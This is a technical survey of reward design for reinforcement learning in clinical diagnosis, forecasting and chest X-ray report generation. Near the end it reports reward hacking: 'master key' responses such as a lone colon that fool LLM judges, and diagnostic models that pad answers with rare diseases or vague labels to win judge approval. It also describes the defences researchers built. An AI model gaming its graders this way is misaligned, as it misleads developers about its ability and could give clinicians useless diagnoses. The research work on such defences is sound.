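Even an agent designed around uncertainty can need labels. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to request tests for patients with one of four abdominal diseases. After each result, the model names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The confidence reward is a log score, clipped so that it cannot become infinitely negative. Both this reward and the supervised training that teaches the model to name the right disease require the patient's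 true diagnosis. By itself, the log score would reward naming a disease that the test results have ruled out and giving it a confidence of 0. The supervised training, which alternates with the confidence training, probably discourages this.

A developer with too few labels for training may still have enough to measure calibration. If the developer marks 200 answers that a model gave with 90 per cent confidence, about 180 should be right, give or take 8, if the model is well calibrated. If only 150 are right, the model is clearly overconfident.

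### Waiting for the outcome

Once an event has been decided, a forecast of it can be scored without an expert. For example, anyone can check in July whether a bill passed by June. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such outcomes to train GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, as a forecasting agent. The training data were 1,028 events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The agent forecast each event at several dates before it was decided. At each date, it could search only news articles already available by then. It could also run calculations before giving a probability for every possible outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score, with a deduction for invalid formats.

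These events had already happened by the time of training, so the agent did not have to wait for them. But the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may have seen the outcomes of resolved questions in its training data. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using forecast dates after the model's release in July 2025.

The agent was tested on events from March to May 2026. The Brier score used here adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so its values are higher than those of a Brier score computed from a single confidence. The uniform forecast gives every outcome the same probability.

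| Forecast | Forecast-Dojo accuracy (%) | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy (%) | FutureX Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 22.9 | 0.771 | 30.6 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6 | 0.731 | 51.3 | 0.612 |
| After training | 50.5 | 0.626 | 57.9 | 0.528 |

Before training, the model picked the right outcome far more often than chance, but its probabilities were only slightly better than uniform ones. Training improved both its accuracy and its probabilities. A better Brier score can come from finding better evidence or from weighing the same evidence better. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence gathered by the trained and untrained models, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the weighing of it. Training on several dates for each event also worked better than training on one.

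The study also found a fault in the way GRPO handles this reward. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening and the rollouts forecast values close to p. If it happens, higher forecasts earn more, and the difference between neighbouring forecasts is proportional to 1 − p. If it does not, lower forecasts earn more, and the difference is proportional to p. The two effects balance when

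0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.2 × p

which gives p = 0.8, the honest forecast. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the two effects equally strong. The upward push then wins 80 per cent of the time at every value of p, and the forecast drifts towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. In their comparison, restoring the division made the Brier score worse but hardly changed how often the most likely outcome was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation, a routine step in the training algorithm, can thus make a proper scoring rule lose its main property.

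*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which an agent forecasts events whose outcomes are not yet known and receives its reward when they resolve. Forecasts generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. Training on long-range questions is slow, because a forecast for next year earns no reward until next year.

Delayed outcomes also work only for questions whose answers later become public. A forecast of tomorrow's river level can be scored as soon as the gauge reports it, but if nobody measured how much land was under water on a morning last March, no later event will reveal it.

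## Radiology reports: rewards for matching text, from judges and from rubrics

Few chest X-ray reports are ever checked against what was really in the patient's chest. A later CT scan may show this, but most patients never have one. Researchers therefore reward a model for how closely its report matches the one a radiologist wrote about the same image.

### Word overlap

Suppose the radiologist wrote "small left pleural effusion", meaning that a little fluid has collected between the left lung and the chest wall. A model that writes "small right pleural effusion" matches three of the four words but names the wrong side, while one that writes "a little fluid around the left lung" is correct but matches only "left".

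BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures such overlap. One version, BLEU-2, combines the share of matching words with the share of matching pairs of neighbouring words. For the report with the wrong side, these shares are 3/4 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is 0.5. The correct paraphrase has no matching pair, so it scores zero. CIDEr, a score from image captioning, is similar but gives more weight to rare phrases.

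Researchers first used these scores to test models and later to train them. In self-critical sequence training, a method older than GRPO, the model generates one report by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word. Training then makes the sampled report more likely if it scores higher than the other report, and less likely if it scores lower.

Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, tried rewarding a model with CIDEr, which scores how closely a report's wording matches the radiologist's reference report. They measured clinical content with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported findings that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's findings that the model reports). On MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training reports, F1 for five common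 findings rose from 44.7 to 50.6 per cent. On reports from another source, the CIDEr score rose from 64.4 to 97.2, but F1 fell from 37.8 to 32.2 per cent. F1 fell because recall dropped from 32.7 to 24.2 per cent, although precision rose from 44.7 to 48.2.

### Rewards for matching findings

Miura and colleagues then rewarded generated reports for using the same medical terms as the reference. In one of their examples, the reference states that there is no left pleural effusion and the generated report describes one, yet "pleural" and "effusion" both count as matches. Their second reward adds a model that checks for contradictions between sentences, and terms in a contradictory sentence don't count. This would catch the error, but the model classified only 77.8 per cent of test pairs correctly.

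In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) converted the generated report and the reference into graphs of entities and relations, and used the F1 between the graphs as the reward. The model that produces the graphs was trained on RadGraph, a set of reports in which radiologists marked the entities and the relations between them. Each observation is marked as present, uncertain or absent, and relations record where an observation is and which words modify it.

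CheXbert, another common tool, labels each of 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The table compares five phrases with "small left pleural effusion", on the assumption that RadGraph treats each descriptive word as one entity and that "no" and "possible" change only the label of "effusion".

| Generated text | F1 for words | CheXbert status | F1 for RadGraph entities |
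|---|---|---|---|
| small right pleural effusion | 0.75 | same | 0.75 |
| large left pleural effusion | 0.75 | same | 0.75 |
| no left pleural effusion | 0.75 | different | 0.57 |
| possible small left pleural effusion | 0.89 | different | 0.75 |
| a little fluid around the left lung | 0.18 | same, if recognised | 0.25 |

CheXbert detects the changes in negation and certainty but not those in side and size. RadGraph detects all four errors but penalizes the wrong side no more than the wrong size. Comparing complete relations doesn't help, because "right" modifies "pleural" just as "left" did, and three of the four items still match. In a report with 20 entities, naming the wrong side would lower the score by only 5 per cent. *RadSEM* (2026) describes finer labels that attach side, location, severity and size to each finding, so a scorer can reject the whole finding if the side is wrong.

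Even so, these rewards improved the reports' clinical content. The best version of Delbrouck and colleagues' reward, which checked whether each entity had any relation, raised F1 for the five common findings on MIMIC-CXR from 44.8 to 62.2 per cent. The version that compared complete relations reached only 51.4 per cent, perhaps because it was too strict.

### What an F1 reward encourages

An F1 reward also affects how readily a model reports a doubtful finding. If *m* items match, the model's report has *g* items and the reference has *r*, then

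F1 = 2m / (g + r)

Adding an item raises the expected F1 if its probability of matching is greater than m / (g + r), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, the model gains by reporting any finding with more than a 20 per cent chance of matching. This may partly explain why Miura and colleagues' reward for matching terms led to over-reporting, with recall at 73.2 per cent and precision at 46.3 per cent. Adding the contradiction check lowered recall to 65.1 per cent and raised precision to 50.3 per cent.

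Labels for uncertainty do not solve this problem. A model that writes "possible effusion" matches only if the radiologist also expressed doubt, so the reward trains it to predict the radiologist's wording. A proper scoring rule for stated confidence would instead give the model the highest reward, on average, for reporting its honest probability. In one of Miura and colleagues' examples, the radiologist wrote that mild oedema (fluid in the lung) "cannot be excluded", and the model trained with the contradiction check reported mild oedema without qualification.

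A reward for findings can also make reports too short. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model with several rewards. With a RadGraph reward that required complete relations to match, the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93. F1 for CheXbert's labels fell from 49.0 to 34.1 per cent, while a more lenient RadGraph score rose only from 19.0 to 20.1. Both clinical scores were higher when the reward also covered wording. RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph with CheXbert labels and a measure of similar wording, raised the CheXbert score to 57.0 and the RadGraph score to 25.8, and reports averaged 171 characters.

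Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* that most tokens in a report are template-like and that training can easily overlook the rare, clinically important ones.

### Judges that compare whole reports

A judge model can accept a paraphrase and treat naming the wrong side of the body as a serious error. GREEN, a judge for radiology reports, lists false findings, missed findings, and errors of location and severity, then turns them into a score.

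The scores agree with experts only weakly. In *RadEval* (2025), the rank correlation between GREEN's scores and the number of significant errors that experts found was −0.18 across 624 reports, whereas a perfect measure would have a correlation near −1. *ReEvalMed* (2025) tested whether scores fall for clinically significant errors and stay high for harmless differences, and found no measure that did both well. CheXbert gave high scores in both cases, while RadGraph penalised both serious errors and harmless differences. GREEN was better than most at penalising serious errors, especially missing details and errors in severity.

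Even a perfect judge of this kind would only compare the model's report with the radiologist's. If the radiologist missed a small effusion that the model found, the judge would count it as a false finding. If both missed it, the judge would find no error.

### Testing a trained model with radiologists

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, tested a model trained on text rewards with radiologists who could see the images. The model, UniRG-CXR, starts from Qwen3-VL-8B. It learned from more than 560,000 X-ray studies, first by imitating the reports and then by reinforcement learning. The first reward was

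0.370 × similar wording + 0.253 × matching CheXbert labels + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

In a second stage, the researchers added 0.5 / (errors + 1) to the reward, using a language model to count a report's errors against the reference. Removing an error raises this term more when the report has fewer errors. Removing the only error adds 0.25, but going from five errors to four adds less than 0.02.

Four radiologists, each with 5 to 10 years' experience, rated reports from four models. They saw the current X-ray, any earlier one and the available clinical context. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and average numbers of errors per report. The last two columns show clinically significant false findings and omissions separately.

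| Model | Overall | Factual accuracy | All errors | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

This is good evidence that a model trained largely on text rewards can write useful reports. UniRG-CXR had the best average in every column, with its clearest lead in factual accuracy, but its lead over GPT-5 in total errors was very small. The unrounded averages in the last two columns are all consistent with 120 ratings per model, such as 30 reports rated by four people. In that case, the lead would be about 11 errors across the 120 ratings. The radiologists agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings.

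UniRG-CXR left out about three times as many significant findings as it invented. One of its reports mentioned only a small right effusion and an opacity in the right lung. A radiologist found that the report had missed a left effusion, an enlarged heart and a feeding tube, among other things.

The ratings do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the radiologists did not rate the model before that stage. In a separate experiment on MIMIC-CXR, adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the main automatic score from 0.96 to 1.11. That score is the inverse of RadCliQ, so it measures much the same things as the first reward. The same overlap affects a comparison with training on a judge's verdict alone, which scored 0.77 against 1.23 for the full method. The judge-trained model may have been worse, but the score favoured the full method because it was trained on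 RadCliQ's components.

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a smaller test in which six physicians compared a trained system's reports with the original ones, without knowing which was which. Their votes split almost evenly, slightly favouring the system. But they saw only ten images, and a system that made a dangerous error in one report out of 20 would make none in ten reports about 60 per cent of the time.

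### Linking findings to places in the image

A reward can also check where the model locates a finding. Gundersen and colleagues trained versions of their model to draw boxes, using a reward based on geometric overlap. The score for locating abnormalities rose from 44.2 to 45.9 per cent, and the score for locating anatomical regions rose from 82.1 to 84.5 per cent. But they trained report writing and box drawing separately, so the box reward did not check the written reports.

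Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two. Before writing the report, their model lists anatomical regions, draws a box around each and describes what it finds there. The reward for each region is

overlap + (RadGraph F1 of the description, if overlap > 0.25)

Right and left lung regions barely overlap, so a model that puts the effusion in the wrong lung gets almost no reward for that region, however well it words the description. Within the same lung the threshold is lenient, since two boxes of equal size can be offset sideways by almost 60 per cent of their width and still pass.

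Each part of the reward failed on its own. With only the overlap reward, the model drew accurate boxes but repeated the same findings. With only the description reward, it attached correct findings to the wrong regions and did worse than with no reward. This shows that rewarding matching text does not ensure spatial accuracy. With both rewards combined, the model's RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 27.9 per cent, against 26.7 for UniRG-CXR.

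The boxes outline anatomical regions, not abnormalities. A correct box shows that the model can locate the lower part of the left lung, but not that it has detected fluid there. The reward for the description still depends on what the radiologist wrote.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, trained a model called ARIVE to inspect anatomical regions one at a time. Training it only to imitate reports gave a GREEN score of 0.335. Adding written reasoning lowered the score to 0.314, and including views of the relevant regions raised it only to 0.320. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.360, with rewards for box position, for findings in the reasoning and in the report, and for RadGraph matches. Because these rewards were all added together, the result does not show how much the box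 reward contributed.

In blinded grading, experts rated ARIVE's reports as competitive with those of leading models. Reviewers identified more faulty reports when they could read the model's reasoning, but they took longer. The reasoning can therefore help a person check a report even when the reward cannot establish that the report is correct.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the list for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion has a title, a description and a weight, and belongs to one of four categories:

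- Essential criteria cover critical facts or safety checks.
- Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional criteria cover style or extra depth.
- Pitfalls describe common mistakes or omissions.

A judge can mark each criterion as met or unmet, then divide the weight of the met criteria by the total weight. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list and give a single score. Suppose a rubric for the effusion gives a weight of 5 to naming the left side, 3 to calling the effusion small and 1 to being brief. Under the first method, the correct paraphrase about fluid around the left lung scores 9/9. "Small right pleural effusion" scores 4/9, or 0.44, although word overlap ranked it above the paraphrase.

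The wrong report still earns almost half the reward, even though under the instructions for writing rubrics, omitting an Essential item invalidates the response. A weighted sum doesn't enforce this rule. A developer could set the reward to zero whenever a report fails an Essential criterion, but the model would then get no credit for partial progress.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method in medicine on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that a model grades against criteria written by physicians. A model trained with their best rubric reward scored roughly 30 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge's single overall rating, which suggests that specific criteria give a more useful signal. But HealthBench also uses a judge and a rubric, so a model that has learned to satisfy judges could score well in both training and testing. HealthBench contains no X-rays,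 so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find an effusion.

Rubrics can also supplement an external check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. Other work used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematics that a reward for the final answer would have missed.

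### Empty answers and vague diagnoses

A judge can give a high score to text with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer. Some accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" with no solution after it. The paper calls these responses "master keys" because the same one can work on many questions. Like the robot's false pose, a master key may be rare before training, but a policy that finds one can get the reward on almost any question without solving it.

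To fix this, the researchers trained new judges, called Master-RMs, on added examples of empty openings marked as wrong. The 32-billion-parameter version resisted the known master keys and still judged ordinary answers well, with accuracies of 95.2 and 86.8 per cent on two public tests, higher than GPT-4o's. The repair works against this kind of trick, but a policy trained against the new judge for a long time might still find another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly criticises existing defences, which usually either require developers to know the misleading feature in advance or repair the judge once without watching for later exploitation. It proposes monitoring for exploitation throughout training.

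Models giving medical answers can exploit a judge in subtler ways. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models learned to add rare diseases to every case because these occasionally matched the reference. They also learned to give broad diagnoses that the judge accepted for many diseases. For example, "lung disease" is true of a patient with pneumonia but gives a doctor little help.

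The researchers added a penalty with two tests. The first checks for contradictions with the reference or with basic medical knowledge, such as a diagnosis that is impossible for the patient's sex. The second compares the model's diagnosis with related diseases that doctors had considered but that were wrong, and treats the diagnosis as too vague if it matches most of them. "Lung disease" would fail because it matches both bronchitis and tuberculosis, even though the patient has a lung disease. For the second test, somebody has to supply a good list of wrong alternatives for each case.

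A second judge can reveal some problems. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o and MedGemma scored the accuracy of a model's medical answers. The correlation between their scores fell from 0.62 to 0.31 when the researchers added a learned reward to the training. The drop is a reason to have a person check some of the answers, since it doesn't show which judge was wrong.

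### When the goal is the text

Some requirements concern only the text, so a text-level reward can measure them directly or almost directly. A hospital may want every report to have separate sections for findings and impression (the overall interpretation), use full sentences and keep the impression under 60 words. A program can check the headings and the word count. A judge can assess whether a letter to the patient is polite and avoids unexplained medical terms, and a developer can compare the judge's verdicts with those of patients who read the letters.

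Scores based on wording may also be better suited to these goals. *RadEval* found a correlation of −0.35 between RadCliQ and the number of grammar and readability errors, stronger than GREEN's correlation with significant clinical errors. The difference is uncertain because the result comes from only 105 pairs of reports.

Format rewards stop being useful once the model has learned the format. Liu and colleagues left them out because UniRG-CXR already wrote well-structured reports after imitation training. Musinguzi and colleagues required the correct format before giving any other reward, because adding points for format would have overshadowed the harder goals.

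A "complete" report can mean one that covers every item in a template or one that includes everything wrong with the patient. A judge can confirm from the text that a report mentions the heart, both lungs and any tubes. "No pneumothorax" fills in the template's line about air around the lung, but in one UniRG-CXR report a radiologist marked those words as a clinically significant false finding. Somebody has to examine the X-ray to check that the report includes everything visible in it, and may need another scan to find problems the X-ray doesn't show.

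Readability and accuracy can conflict in a similar way. Removing "cannot be excluded" makes a sentence easier to read, but changes an uncertain finding into a definite one. A developer who rewards plain language could give that reward only when a separate check confirms that the findings, left and right sides, and expressions of doubt are unchanged.
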